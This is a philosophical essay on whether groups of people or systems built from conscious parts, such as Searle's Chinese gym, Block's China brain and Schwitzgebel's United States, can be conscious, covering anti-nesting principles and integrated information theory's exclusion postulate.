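Her consciousness might have disappeared all at once. In that case, replacing one particular neuron made the whole scene disappear, and we could turn her consciousness on and off by switching between that neuron and its agent. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. We could also make the replacements smaller, until exchanging a few molecules determined whether she was conscious.

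Or consciousness might have faded gradually. Chalmers imagines a person at an intermediate stage, Joe, at a basketball game. (Joe's replacement parts are silicon chips, but agents would serve as well.) Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is deafening and his head is throbbing. If his experience has faded, he actually sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. He reasons as well as anybody, yet he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and cannot find out. Chalmers considers this much less plausible than Joe's experiences being as vivid as he says they are. If they are, and the same is true at every other stage, the room at the end has experiences too.

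Searle had already described the middle stages differently. In his version, the patient notices that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's head could be the new belief that he is going blind. His remaining neurons work as they always did, and the replacements do what the original neurons did, so his beliefs would have to change without any change in how his brain works.

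A companion argument concerns what the experiences are like. Suppose that a system of silicon or of agents saw blue where the woman sees red, and that it replaced her brain a tenth at a time. At least one step must change the colour enough to notice, since ten unnoticeable differences do not lead from red to blue. Now suppose that the replacement for that tenth is installed beside the original, with a switch between them. As somebody flips the switch back and forth, the apple changes colour before her eyes, but she never notices, because her judgments depend on an organisation that has stayed the same. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to accept than the case of Joe.

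The agents needn't share any of these experiences. In Chalmers's account, the last agent only passes effects from one slip of paper to the next, so she doesn't see the apple, just as the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. This argument adds to the virtual mind reply a reason to believe that the virtual mind exists.

### Where a critic can stop the replacement

Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument and doesn't claim that it's a proof. A critic can object to it at several points, and some of these objections matter more for the gym than for a silicon brain.

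One is the claim that the replacements are possible. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle of organisational invariance could hold even if every conscious system were made of neurons or similar cells, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the required organisation. This is a serious worry for a gym of human beings. A neuron responds within thousandths of a second, and while half of the brain is still biological, every agent has to keep that pace, which no person could do. Chalmers can stipulate faster agents, but to get from them to an ordinary gym he needs another step, in which the whole system slows down enormously. The argument about Joe doesn't cover that step, since the slowed system no longer behaves as the woman did.

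A critic can also accept that Joe is wrong about his experiences. Chalmers's evidence against this is that rational people who are paying attention are generally right about what they feel. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but he sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Still, all of this evidence comes from people with ordinary brains. Someone who gives no weight to a wholly artificial system's claim to be in pain has little reason to trust the same claim from a half-artificial one.

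Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a related objection to the switch. If the signals that reach the front of the brain are exactly the same before and after, he sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change in experience. This seems right. If experience depends partly on something besides organisation, we should expect introspection to miss such a change, because introspection works through the organisation. Chalmers can reply that we would then have no assurance that our own experiences aren't constantly changing unnoticed as the molecules in our brains change. That is a real drawback of the objection, though a critic might accept it.

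The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a similar replacement in 1980 and drew the opposite conclusion about meaning. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, you would probably keep speaking as you do now but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. The thought experiment alone evidently doesn't settle whether meaning would survive. Chalmers asks what the middle of the process would be like, and anyone who agrees with Pylyshyn needs to answer that question.

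A critic could also object to the step in which the agents merge. While there are billions of agents, many parts act on one another at the same time. When only one is left, the slips of paper do nothing until she reaches them, and every effect passes through her. Someone who thinks that experience depends on parts acting together could accept that the gym has experiences but deny that the room does. They would then have to say what happens when half of the agents have merged, and choose again between experience disappearing suddenly and fading gradually.

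Even if every step works, the conclusion applies only to a gym that copies a conscious brain neuron by neuron. Searle's gym simulates an artificial network that answers questions, and that network may be organised quite differently from a brain. Chalmers argues from the brain copy that once one system of people or papers can have a mind, Searle can no longer say that no program could produce one. Which other systems have minds remains open, and we have no chain of replacements linking the gym Searle describes to a person.

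### Block's doubt about the China brain

Block accepts the systems reply to Searle, or at least was one of the first to argue for it. But he also gave the most influential reason for doubting that a crowd could have experience. He was arguing against the simplest kind of functionalism, which identifies each mental state with a state in a machine table. *Troubles with Functionalism* explains such tables with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes five- and ten-cent coins.

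| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody puts in a nickel | Gives nothing and goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke and goes to state 1 |
| Somebody puts in a dime | Gives a Coke and stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel and goes to state 1 |

State 2 is whatever makes the machine behave this way after it has received one nickel. It could be the position of a lever or an electrical charge. A functionalist of this kind thinks that a person's wants and pains are states in a much larger table, though no functionalist thinks that the machine wants a nickel.

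In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block first imagines a robot with a human-looking body and a hollow head full of little men. Lights in the head show what the senses are receiving, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M if light 17 comes on while the card shows G. Together, the men carry out every line of the table that describes you. The China brain gives the same work to the citizens of a country. It needs to run for only an hour, because having your organisation depends on what the system *would* do with other inputs, and every citizen is ready to respond correctly throughout that hour.

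Block argues that if the theory is right, having a certain pain is the same thing as being in a certain state of the table. The robot can be in that state. So if there is nothing it is like to be the robot, the pain and the state are different things. Block says there is "prima facie doubt" whether the robot has any mental states at all, especially experiences, though he doesn't claim to know that it feels nothing. He says any doubt about the robot is also a doubt about the theory.

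Block concedes that this doubt might be worthless, and that a hunk of grey matter doesn't look like a promising seat of experience either. But each of us knows from our own case that a brain can have experiences, which is an overwhelming reason to ignore any doubts about brains. Nobody has a comparable reason to ignore the doubt about the robot. He adds that its screams and winces don't provide one, because the best explanation for them is that somebody designed the robot to imitate ours. He concludes that functionalists bear the burden of proof because their theory has a bizarre consequence.

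The point about imitation is weaker than it looks, because an artificial heart really pumps blood even though engineers designed it to imitate a natural one. The designers' aims explain why the robot has the states it has, but we can't infer from them whether a state that causes a wince is a pain.

Block's demand for a reason is fair, and Chalmers tries to meet it with his argument. But the two disagree less than one might expect. To refute the claim that pain *is* a functional state, Block needs only the mere possibility of a painless robot. Chalmers allows that such a robot may be possible in the sense that its description contains no contradiction, but he denies that it could exist under the actual laws of nature.

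Chalmers's argument may not apply to Block's robot. Each little man is responsible for one line of a table, and most of them will never do anything. None of them stands in for a neuron, so we can't build the robot by replacing neurons one at a time. Someone can therefore hold that a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain is conscious but the robot is not. The philosopher Andy Clark takes a position of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he follows William Lycan in granting that experience could be absent when the functional units are large, and thinks that functionalists should describe the mind at a finer grain, such as that of a neural network. The version of the China brain in which every citizen plays a neuron and telephones others has this finer grain, so Block's doubt is harder to defend there.

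### Size, speed and intuition

Block thought that a billion people might be enough, but the number depends greatly on what the table describes. Thirty neurons that can each be on or off have about 1.07 billion combined states. If the table listed every such state, with one citizen for each line, Block's China could imitate only about thirty neurons. This doesn't rule out the China brain in principle, but a system that imitated a whole brain this way would have to be much larger than a country. A table of psychological states might be shorter, though nobody knows whether a billion lines would be enough for a person.

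If the single man in the room updates one neuron a second and the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, he needs more than 3,000 years to complete one round of updates to every neuron. A thought that takes the brain a hundred rounds would take him over 300,000 years. People who picture the Chinese room and report that nothing in it understands anything are not picturing a process this slow.

Daniel Dennett thinks that speed itself matters, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to save itself is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complicated it is. Block disagrees. He imagines beings so slow that they look almost lifeless to us until we speed up a film of them. Then we see them talking to one another and saying, among other things, that they can make sense of us only in slow motion. Maudlin also denies that thought or consciousness requires any particular speed. If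 we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

Dennett is probably right that intelligence depends on speed, and the others are probably right that understanding doesn't. Calling somebody quick-witted compares their speed with that of the events they have to deal with, but grasping what a sentence means involves no such comparison. Even so, slowness can distort our judgment. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares this effect to the Churchlands' magnet, whose waves are too slow for us to see and so don't strike us as light. Slow steps on paper may strike us as mere clerical work for the same reason.

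Pinker also mentions a story in which aliens discover that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that meat can think. Chalmers similarly argues that it is as strange for 10¹¹ neurons to produce experience as for a population to do so, yet neurons do. These comparisons weaken the case against the China brain, since the same feeling of absurdity would have misled us about ourselves, but they are not evidence that it is conscious. We know that brains can produce experience because we are conscious ourselves, but no citizen of Block's China can check in that way whether the country is conscious.

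### What people say about groups

Block's argument starts from a conclusion that he expects his readers to find absurd, so it matters whether other people find it absurd too. In ratings that Knobe and Prinz collected in 2008, people judged that a company could intend things but hardly feel joy, which suggests that many do. In *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010), Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared people in the United States with people in Hong Kong. They found that reluctance to credit groups with experience depended partly on culture and was weaker in Hong Kong. They concluded that philosophers can't assume everyone shares this intuition.

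In *Thinking Things and Feeling Things* (2013), Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols questioned whether people believe that groups themselves think. If people are only talking about a company's members when they say what the company wants, the ratings don't show that they believe in group minds that think without feeling.

Such experiments bear on how far Block can rely on the word "absurd". If his doubt comes from a way of talking about groups that varies between Boston and Hong Kong, functionalists have less of an objection to answer. But even if people agreed about the China brain itself, that would not tell us whether it feels anything, since they have no more access to its experience than Block has.

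In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers conducted among professional philosophers, about 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the Chinese room doesn't understand, and about 18 per cent towards the view that it does. The Churchlands agree that the room doesn't understand but reject Searle's argument, so the survey doesn't show that two-thirds of philosophers accept it.

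## The view that conscious beings cannot have conscious parts

The players in the Chinese gym are conscious people. If no conscious being can have conscious parts, the gym has no experiences, no matter how many players it has or how exactly they copy a brain. Chalmers's critics could use the same rule to decide where to stop his chain of replacements, since the woman looking at the apple would lose consciousness as soon as a conscious agent replaced one of her neurons. The rule concerns only experience, so it doesn't settle whether the gym understands Chinese.

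A rule that forbids one conscious being from existing inside another is called an anti-nesting principle. Such a principle would be especially useful to functionalists, because it would let them keep their theory and still deny that Block's billion citizens together feel pain.

### Putnam's condition

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam built an anti-nesting principle into an early version of functionalism. He proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, not a physical or chemical state of its brain. He thought that octopuses feel pain and that creatures from other planets might too. If pain were a brain state, all these creatures would have to share one physical state when in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could ever be in that state. Putnam thought they were much more likely to share a functional organisation.

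He described that organisation with a table of rules like Block's, but with each line giving the probabilities of the next state and output. On his account, a creature that can feel pain must have something like preferences, be able to learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage to its body. It is in pain when it receives certain sensory inputs, which it strongly prefers to avoid.

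Putnam added that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that separately have this kind of organisation. The only reason he gave was to rule out counting a swarm of bees as a single being that feels pain.

The condition excludes the gym because every player could feel pain on their own. It doesn't matter whether any player is in pain at the time, or what the players are doing. If we replaced them with unconscious machines that passed the same tokens in the same order, the condition would no longer exclude the gym, which might then be able to feel pain. This is awkward for a functionalist because the gym's organisation would be the same in both cases.

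### Tiny people in the brain

*Troubles with Functionalism* treats Putnam's condition as an ad hoc attempt to get rid of counterexamples, and argues that no version of it works. If the condition means that a creature in pain can't consist *entirely* of parts that could feel pain, it doesn't exclude Block's robot with little men in its head, because the robot's mechanical body and sense organs feel nothing. If a single such part is enough to exclude the whole, the condition implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites don't feel pain.

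The stricter version wrongly implies that you can't feel pain. All of you except your left hand is a part of you, and that part could feel pain without the hand, since people who have lost a hand still feel pain. Defenders of the stricter version could say that the rest of you isn't a separate part while the hand is attached, but they would then need a rule for which parts count.

Block tries to improve the condition so that it rules out pain in a whole only if the sentient parts also play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation. The revised condition is consistent with pregnant women feeling pain and still excludes the robot. Block then gives a counterexample to it.

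Block imagines a distant region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the people are much smaller than our elementary particles. They discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, staff them with experts on particle physics, and fly them so that whole fleets behave like oxygen or carbon. You settle in the region without knowing this. You breathe the air and eat the plants, and within a few years your body consists mainly of spaceships. The crews are sentient, and your body's organisation depends on how they fly the ships. Block thinks you could still feel pain as well as ever, because the electrochemical workings of your synapses haven't changed.

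Block's example suggests that having conscious parts does not by itself prevent a whole from being conscious. He concludes that the important factor seems to be how the parts' minds contribute to the working of the whole. The crews change only your microphysics, and no test in psychology or neurophysiology would reveal them. The little men in the robot's head, however, do work with no counterpart in human neurophysiology, so Block can still doubt that the robot has experiences.

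Schwitzgebel and others retell the case on a larger scale, in which a tiny conscious organism enters your brain and chooses to do the work of one neuron. Under the strict principle, you would immediately lose consciousness, even though you would still behave normally and report your experiences. Block asks what he should say if X-rays showed thousands of trained fleas in his head, each carrying out one line of the table. He can't decide whether he would still know that he had experiences. If the fleas could feel pain, then even under the improved condition he would have to conclude from an X-ray that none of his toothaches had ever hurt.

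### Antheads and the United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) imagines visitors from a planet near the star Antares. They look like woolly mammoths and think about ten times more slowly than we do, but are otherwise much like human beings. They learn our languages, join our companies and love Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect is a fraction of a millimetre long and has its own nervous system, and the interactions between the insects produce the visitors' behaviour. No individual insect knows who Shakespeare was. Schwitzgebel calls the visitors antheads and thinks materialists, who hold that minds are wholly physical, should accept that antheads are conscious.

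The antheads resemble Block's robot, yet Block doubts that the robot feels anything. Their origins may be part of the reason to judge them differently. The robot's designers made it to imitate us, whereas the antheads' ancestors were ant colonies living in partnership with a mobile hive, so Block couldn't dismiss their winces as imitation. Still, a reader who learned about the insects might also come to doubt that an anthead feels anything, and Schwitzgebel can't refute that reader by pointing out how well the antheads talk.

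The antheads support one premise of a longer argument:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would also be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some such aliens could be scattered in space or have many small animals for a brain, so a group can be conscious.
4. Since rabbits are conscious, a group doesn't have to be very clever to be conscious.
5. The United States is a group with the features that materialists usually take to make brains conscious, and it has them at least as much as a rabbit does.

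Schwitzgebel concludes that if materialism is true, the United States probably has experiences of its own, over and above those of its citizens.

To support the third premise, he also imagines squid whose thinking is spread over a thousand tentacles. The tentacles can detach and swim away while still exchanging light signals, so the squid keeps thinking as a single animal even when it is in pieces. If we accept that such a squid is conscious, the physical gaps between American citizens are no reason to deny that the United States is conscious.

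The argument depends most on its fifth premise. Schwitzgebel first compares amounts of information. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between its neurons. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light receptors. If one three-hundredth of what stimulates those receptors counts as information from other people, the United States also has about 10¹⁴ connections. This count is generous, because light from a painted wall reaches millions of receptors but the painter doesn't respond to them, whereas neurons respond to one another all the time.

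Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious either. He adds that the country pursues goals and keeps track of itself. Its army goes around a mountain instead of crashing into it, its census counts its residents, and its State Department announces its position to other countries. He asks whether a hamster shows more intelligence than this.

Schwitzgebel considers several ways for materialists to avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious. They could say that only beings with language are conscious, but that would exclude dogs and human infants, and the United States does seem to issue statements. They could say that consciousness requires neurons, or whatever causal powers of neurons Searle has in mind, but they would have to name the feature that matters, and the best-developed candidates are features the United States also has.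 Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given reasons to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists, or a reason to distrust general theories of consciousness.

One could also resist the argument by using an anti-nesting principle to reject its third premise. Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam never explains why an actual swarm of bees couldn't feel pain as a single subject, or why no swarm could ever evolve to do so. This objection to Putnam is fair, but there might be a better anti-nesting principle that can be justified.

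### Abilities borrowed from the members

In correspondence with Schwitzgebel, Chalmers suggested such a reason without endorsing it. The United States can do complicated things mainly because Americans can, and only slightly because of how they are connected. For example, its army avoids a mountain because the soldiers can see it. Schwitzgebel illustrates the idea with an anthead that has only two little people in its hump, who steer it by talking to each other. It seems natural to say that the only minds there are those of the two people.

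Schwitzgebel argues that Chalmers would need two claims to exclude the United States on this ground. One is that the country has *no* relevant abilities that arise mainly from the relations between people, which would be risky to assert without evidence. The other is that no system can be conscious largely because of what its subsystems can do. But a rabbit may spot a snake mainly because of work within its visual system, which passes the result to the rest of the brain. Global workspace theories hold more generally that specialised subsystems do most of the brain's work and that consciousness arises when they make their results widely available. Schwitzgebel also thinks that two people chatting are too different from 300 million people exchanging huge amounts of information for us to apply the same intuition to both.

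His reply weakens the objection as a general rule, but it doesn't show that the country is more like a rabbit than like the two people in the hump. A single citizen can plan a journey, which a rabbit's visual system can't do.

This objection does not apply to the Chinese gym in any case. None of the players knows Chinese, so the gym's ability to answer in Chinese comes almost entirely from the connections between them.

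The philosopher Fred Dretske, also in correspondence, objected that the country's representations depend on the conscious states of others. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer, and representing the temperature in this way doesn't make the mercury conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that the citizens are parts of the country and not outside users of it. His answer leaves open whether the right kind of dependence on conscious parts might count just as much against the country's being conscious.

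### Kammerer's restricted principle

François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, tries to say which kind. He assumes that some theory tells us which organisation is normally enough for a given conscious state, and he adds an exception to it. Even with that organisation, the whole does not have the state if at least one of its parts meets two conditions:

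- **A.** The part plays a role in the whole's organisation that it can play only by having conscious thoughts, wishes or other states about the whole, such as what it is, what it does or what it should do.
- **B.** If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would lose the organisation that counts, and would have no other organisation sufficient for the state.

Roughly, if something seems to have a mind only because its parts are consciously thinking about it, then it doesn't have one. For example, a car and its driver together avoid obstacles and find their way home, but only because the driver knows where the car is and where it should go.

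Kammerer's principle allows the antheads to be conscious. Condition A fails because their insects have no conscious thoughts about the whole creature, and condition B fails because simple neurons could do the insects' work. If a tiny organism takes over from one of your neurons, it may know that it is inside you, but B still fails because a neuron did the same job before, so you stay conscious.

According to Kammerer, the United States meets both conditions. Its citizens think about their country and what it ought to do. If neurons or simple computers replaced them, or if the inhabitants did not know that they formed a group, nothing like the country's complex behaviour would remain.

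Kammerer doesn't discuss the gym, but we can apply his conditions to it. A player could count her tokens and follow her list while believing she was taking part in a strange party game, or without wondering what it was for. Her role requires no thought about the gym, and a simple counting device could fill it. So neither condition seems to hold, and the principle gives us no reason to deny that the gym is conscious. Searle mentions the players' ignorance in arguing that the gym understands nothing, but that ignorance helps keep Kammerer's principle from ruling out the gym's consciousness.

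The trainer is a harder case, because she has to judge whether the gym has answered correctly and shout corrections. Discussing a similar example, Kammerer distinguishes a single intervention that changes an organisation from a lasting contribution that is part of it. Brain surgery, for instance, changes a brain without becoming part of how it works. So the trainer's thoughts about the gym don't count against its being conscious if she leaves once the lists are right, though they might if she has to stay and steer every answer.

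The principle also applies to individual conscious states. Suppose that some clever organisms replace a few of your neurons and make you talk about a theorem too hard for any human being. While they have to keep steering your words, you have no conscious thoughts about the theorem, though you hear yourself discussing it and your other experiences continue. If they instead alter your brain once and leave you able to discuss the theorem unaided, the thoughts about it are yours.

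Kammerer supports the principle with a version of Occam's razor, the advice to assume no more than an explanation requires. We don't credit a puppet with a mind, because the puppeteer's mind explains what the puppet does. Similarly, he argues, what Americans think about their country explains what the country does, so we don't need to assume that the country has a mind of its own.

This argument supports a weaker claim than the principle. If the citizens' thoughts explain everything the country does, its behaviour gives us no evidence of another mind, but the country might have one anyway. Kammerer also starts from a theory on which a certain organisation is normally enough for consciousness, so anyone who accepts that theory has a reason to think the country is conscious that doesn't depend on explaining its behaviour.

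### Leo and the Tonga Trench

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has seen, but raises three objections to it.

The first is that Kammerer concedes the main point. Schwitzgebel chose the United States because he thought it the most plausible example, but he mainly wants to show that some actual or easily arranged group of people would be conscious if materialism is true. Kammerer's principle allows this for groups whose members don't need to think about the group. It might even allow it for the United States as Schwitzgebel understands it, a scattered object made up of residents, their computers and other belongings, and perhaps the air between them. When Americans think about their country, they may instead have in mind a government, a nation or a stretch of land.

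The second objection is about a man called Leo, a member of a conscious group. He helps the group see the Tonga Trench, deep in the Pacific, by handling the video feeds from one sector of it. He does exactly the same work every day, but his reasons for doing it change.

| Day | Leo's reasons | Does he need to think of the group to do his work? | Is the group conscious of the sector? |
|---|---|---|---|
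| Monday | He doesn't know that the group exists | No | Yes |
| Tuesday | He learns about the group and carries on as before | No | Yes |
| Wednesday | He is depressed and carries on only so that the group won't lose its view | Yes | No |
| Thursday | He feels better and no longer needs this reason | No | Yes |

Nobody else notices that Leo hesitated on Wednesday, and the group processes the same information and reports the same things throughout. Yet if a motive can make a thought "required", Kammerer's principle seems to imply that the group loses its visual experience on Wednesday and regains it on Thursday. Kammerer could answer that the thought isn't really required, since Leo managed without it on Monday. But Schwitzgebel argues that if Kammerer sets the standard too high, hardly anything will meet condition A, because functionalists think that any task can be broken down into simple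 steps that don't need consciousness.

Kammerer has a better answer than Schwitzgebel allows, because he can ask what the job requires rather than what Leo needs to get through the day. He already reads condition B this way when he says that neurons could do the work of the antheads' insects. Someone who had never heard of the group could handle the feeds, so Leo's job never meets the conditions, and the group sees the trench all week. A diplomat's job is different, since nobody can negotiate for a country without thinking about that country. On this reading, a change in Leo's mood no longer turns the group's experience on or off, but it is still unclear what some jobs require, and Schwitzgebel can look for counterexamples among them.

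The same reading keeps the gym from being ruled out as conscious. A player may keep passing tokens only because she is proud of the gym and wants it to succeed, but her job is just to count tokens and follow her list.

Schwitzgebel's third objection is that the appeal to simplicity would rule out too much. We can in principle explain what a person does in terms of cells, and how a baseball breaks a window in terms of particles, but we don't conclude that there are no human minds or baseballs. If Kammerer applies the principle only to minds, it looks designed to rule out a conscious United States. Explanations in terms of groups can also be simpler. For example, saying that an army landed on a certain beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than listing the motives of every general and private.

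The comparison with cells does not fully address Kammerer's objection, which is to adding a mind where *other minds* already explain the behaviour. On the usual view, cells have no minds. The example of the army is a stronger objection to his argument because it shows that simplicity can also be measured by counting the steps in an explanation, and Kammerer gives no reason to prefer counting minds.

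### Later replies

In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), Schwitzgebel returns to Kammerer's principle and asks what it means for a part to represent the whole. Some of an anthead's insects might represent it in a weak sense, for example by keeping track of where its body is. Most Americans don't represent the United States in a demanding sense, which would involve thinking of the country as a single object with experiences of its own. Schwitzgebel suspects that no single sense of "represent" allows antheads to be conscious while ruling out consciousness in the United States.

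However, there seems to be a middle sense. A soldier who thinks her country is at war is thinking about the country, without having a view on whether it has experiences. And even if an insect consciously tracks the position of the anthead's body, condition B still depends on whether something simpler could do the insect's job.

Schwitzgebel also says that on such principles you could lose consciousness by inhaling a tiny person with the right knowledge or motives. Putnam's condition implies this if a single sentient part is enough to stop the whole from being conscious. On Kammerer's principle, it would happen only if the person's thoughts about you were indispensable to your organisation, and you would lose only the conscious states that depended on those thoughts.

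It is harder for Kammerer to explain why a part's thoughts about the whole should take away the whole's consciousness. He had replied in advance that every theory of consciousness leaves a question of this kind open, since we can always ask why one physical state comes with experience and another does not. But he is adding an exception to theories that already face that question, and the exception needs its own support. Without that support, a functionalist who finds a conscious country unbelievable has as much reason to doubt functionalism as to accept the exception.

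Schwitzgebel thinks anti-nesting principles lead to strange results because they make a being's consciousness depend on more than what happens at its own level. Putnam's condition makes your consciousness depend on parts that may be too small to affect anything you do or say. Under other principles, your consciousness can depend on the larger systems you belong to. Under the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory, it can depend on both your parts and those larger systems.

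## Integrated information theory's rule for which system is conscious

Putnam's condition depends on what the parts of a whole could feel, and Kammerer's principle on what they have to think. Integrated information theory instead compares how integrated the systems are. It assigns a value for integration to every candidate system, whether a cell, a brain or a crowd, and when two candidates share any units, at most one of them is conscious. So a crowd may lack experience because its members are more integrated than it is, or the members may lack experience because the crowd is more integrated than they are.

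The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory identifies consciousness with a kind of information that requires physical integration, not just the right function. The version discussed here comes from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022).

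### Integrated information

In this theory, a system is a set of units that can each be in one of a few states. A neuron, for example, can be firing or silent. The system has causal power over itself to the extent that its present state makes a particular next state, and a particular previous state, more likely than it would be by chance. To measure this power, an experimenter would put the system into every possible state and record the state that follows each one.

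A system's integrated information, written φₛ, is the part of this power that disappears when we cut the system into pieces. To cut it, we replace the signals that cross the divide, in one direction or both, with random noise. Suppose the intact system would go into a certain state with probability p, and the cut system with probability q. The loss is then

p × log₂(p / q)

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, the loss is 0.8 × log₂ 2 = 0.8. If the cut makes no difference, p equals q and the loss is zero. A similar formula measures how much the cut weakens the link between the present state and its likely cause, and the theory uses the smaller of the two results.

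A system can be cut in many ways, and the theory uses the cut that does the least damage after adjusting for how many connections each cut severs. Two dense clusters of neurons joined by one thin fibre therefore have a low value as a pair, however high the value of each cluster, because cutting the fibre changes so little. If signals run from one group of units to another and never come back, the value of the two groups together is zero. Adding units doesn't always raise the value, because a larger set may have more power over itself but spread it over more possible states.

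Whether a system qualifies as conscious depends only on φₛ. A second quantity, Φ or "big phi", measures how much consciousness a qualifying system has. It is the sum of the contributions of the system's subsets and of the overlaps between them.

### Choosing among overlapping systems

Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φₛ at the same time. The exclusion postulate is the requirement that a conscious system consist of one definite set of units, and Albantakis and colleagues apply it by a repeated search. Let U₀ be all the units there are, and start with k = 0:

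Sₖ* = the set S ⊆ Uₖ with the greatest φₛ(S)

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ without the units in Sₖ*

We keep the set of units with the highest value, then search again among the remaining units. Each set we keep is called a complex, and complexes are the conscious systems. Units already in a complex still count as fixed surroundings when we calculate values for the remaining sets.

In Albantakis and colleagues' example, the universe has three units, a, B and C. The pair aB has a value of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and a alone has 0.06. So the pair is a complex, and neither the trio nor a alone is conscious.

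An example with five units and invented values shows more of what the search can do. Five units form 31 possible sets, and we suppose that the 24 missing from the table have a value of zero.

| Set | Invented φₛ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.50 | Kept in the first round |
| BCD | 0.40 | Dropped, because it shares B and C with ABC |
| CDE | 0.35 | Dropped, because it shares C with ABC |
| ABCDE | 0.30 | Dropped, because it contains ABC |
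| DE | 0.25 | Kept in the second round |
| AB | 0.20 | Dropped, because it is part of ABC |
| D | 0.05 | Dropped, because it is part of DE |

The result is two subjects, ABC and DE. DE is conscious with a value of 0.25, while BCD is not conscious with a value of 0.40, so a set's value alone doesn't determine whether it is conscious. DE also overlaps CDE, which has a higher value, but CDE was ruled out earlier because it contains C, which is already part of ABC.

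Suppose that new connections raise the value of ABCDE from 0.30 to 0.49 and leave the other values unchanged. ABC and DE remain separate subjects. If the value of ABCDE then rises to 0.51, all five units become one subject, and ABC and DE stop being subjects although their own values haven't changed.

### Whether experience supports the rule

Supporters of the theory give two grounds for exclusion. One is the axiom that every experience is definite, which they think nobody can coherently deny. For example, someone who wakes up in bed experiences the whole scene in front of her, not just its left half, but she doesn't experience the wall behind her head.

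This may be true of every experience, but it doesn't follow that two experiences cannot depend on the same neurons. Yorkshire and England both have definite borders, and one lies inside the other. Suppose part of the woman's brain supported a second subject who saw only the left half of the room. Both experiences would be definite in the axiom's sense, and neither subject would notice the other. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, write that a visual experience with a left and a right side excludes the possibility that I experience just the left side. That is right about the subject who sees both sides, but it leaves open whether another subject sees only the left.

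The other ground for the rule is the principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most". Albantakis and colleagues argue that if having the greatest φₛ is the reason for counting a set of units as one entity, it is also the reason for refusing to count any overlapping set with less. The inference is sound, but its premise is very close to the rule it is meant to support. A critic can say that a set counts as one entity because its φₛ is above zero, just as a suitcase can be heavy without being the heaviest on the plane. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) restate the rule, saying that several overlapping sets may have positive values and that exclusion is enforced by selecting the set with the largest. This explains why the theory needs some method of selection if subjects can't overlap, but not why they can't overlap.

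The theory's treatment of ties also fits badly with the principle. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest value, both are excluded and the next best untied set is selected. This means that a set with a lower value exists, while the sets that should exist the most do not.

Albantakis and colleagues offer the principle as a good explanation and don't claim it is self-evident, so it seems fair to judge it by what it explains. It does solve one serious problem. A conscious brain minus any one of its neurons is presumably still highly integrated, so without some rule of exclusion, a single head might contain billions of nearly identical subjects.

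But this is a reason to exclude near copies, and a player is not a near copy of the gym. A milder rule could merge sets that share almost all their units and still let a small subject exist inside a much larger one. The theory also lets a unit's causal power count more than once within a complex, where overlapping subsets each have their own causes and effects and all contribute to the experience. Albantakis and colleagues treat these subsets as components, not entities, which restates the ban on overlapping subjects without arguing for it. The grounds for exclusion make it a clear and useful hypothesis, but nothing we know from having experiences forces us to accept it.

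### Neurons and players

A neuron inside a conscious brain must be integrated without being a subject. Albantakis and colleagues require each unit of a complex to be more integrated than any of the unit's own parts, so that the complex doesn't "make something out of nothing." But a unit doesn't have to be more integrated than the larger sets it belongs to. A neuron can therefore be a genuine unit of a conscious brain and still be excluded from having any experience of its own, because the brain is more integrated.

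Under the theory, the same principle determines whether neurons are the right units. The units could instead be groups of neurons or parts of neurons, depending on which choice gives the whole the highest φₛ. Nobody has done this calculation for a brain.

Some neurons may not belong to the main complex. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but Marshall and colleagues say that its circuits are modular and mostly run in one direction, so it is probably not part of the complex. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critical discussion of the theory, the brain may also contain minor complexes, independent subsystems with a minimal consciousness of their own. A neuron that belonged to no larger complex could in principle be one, if its own value was above zero.

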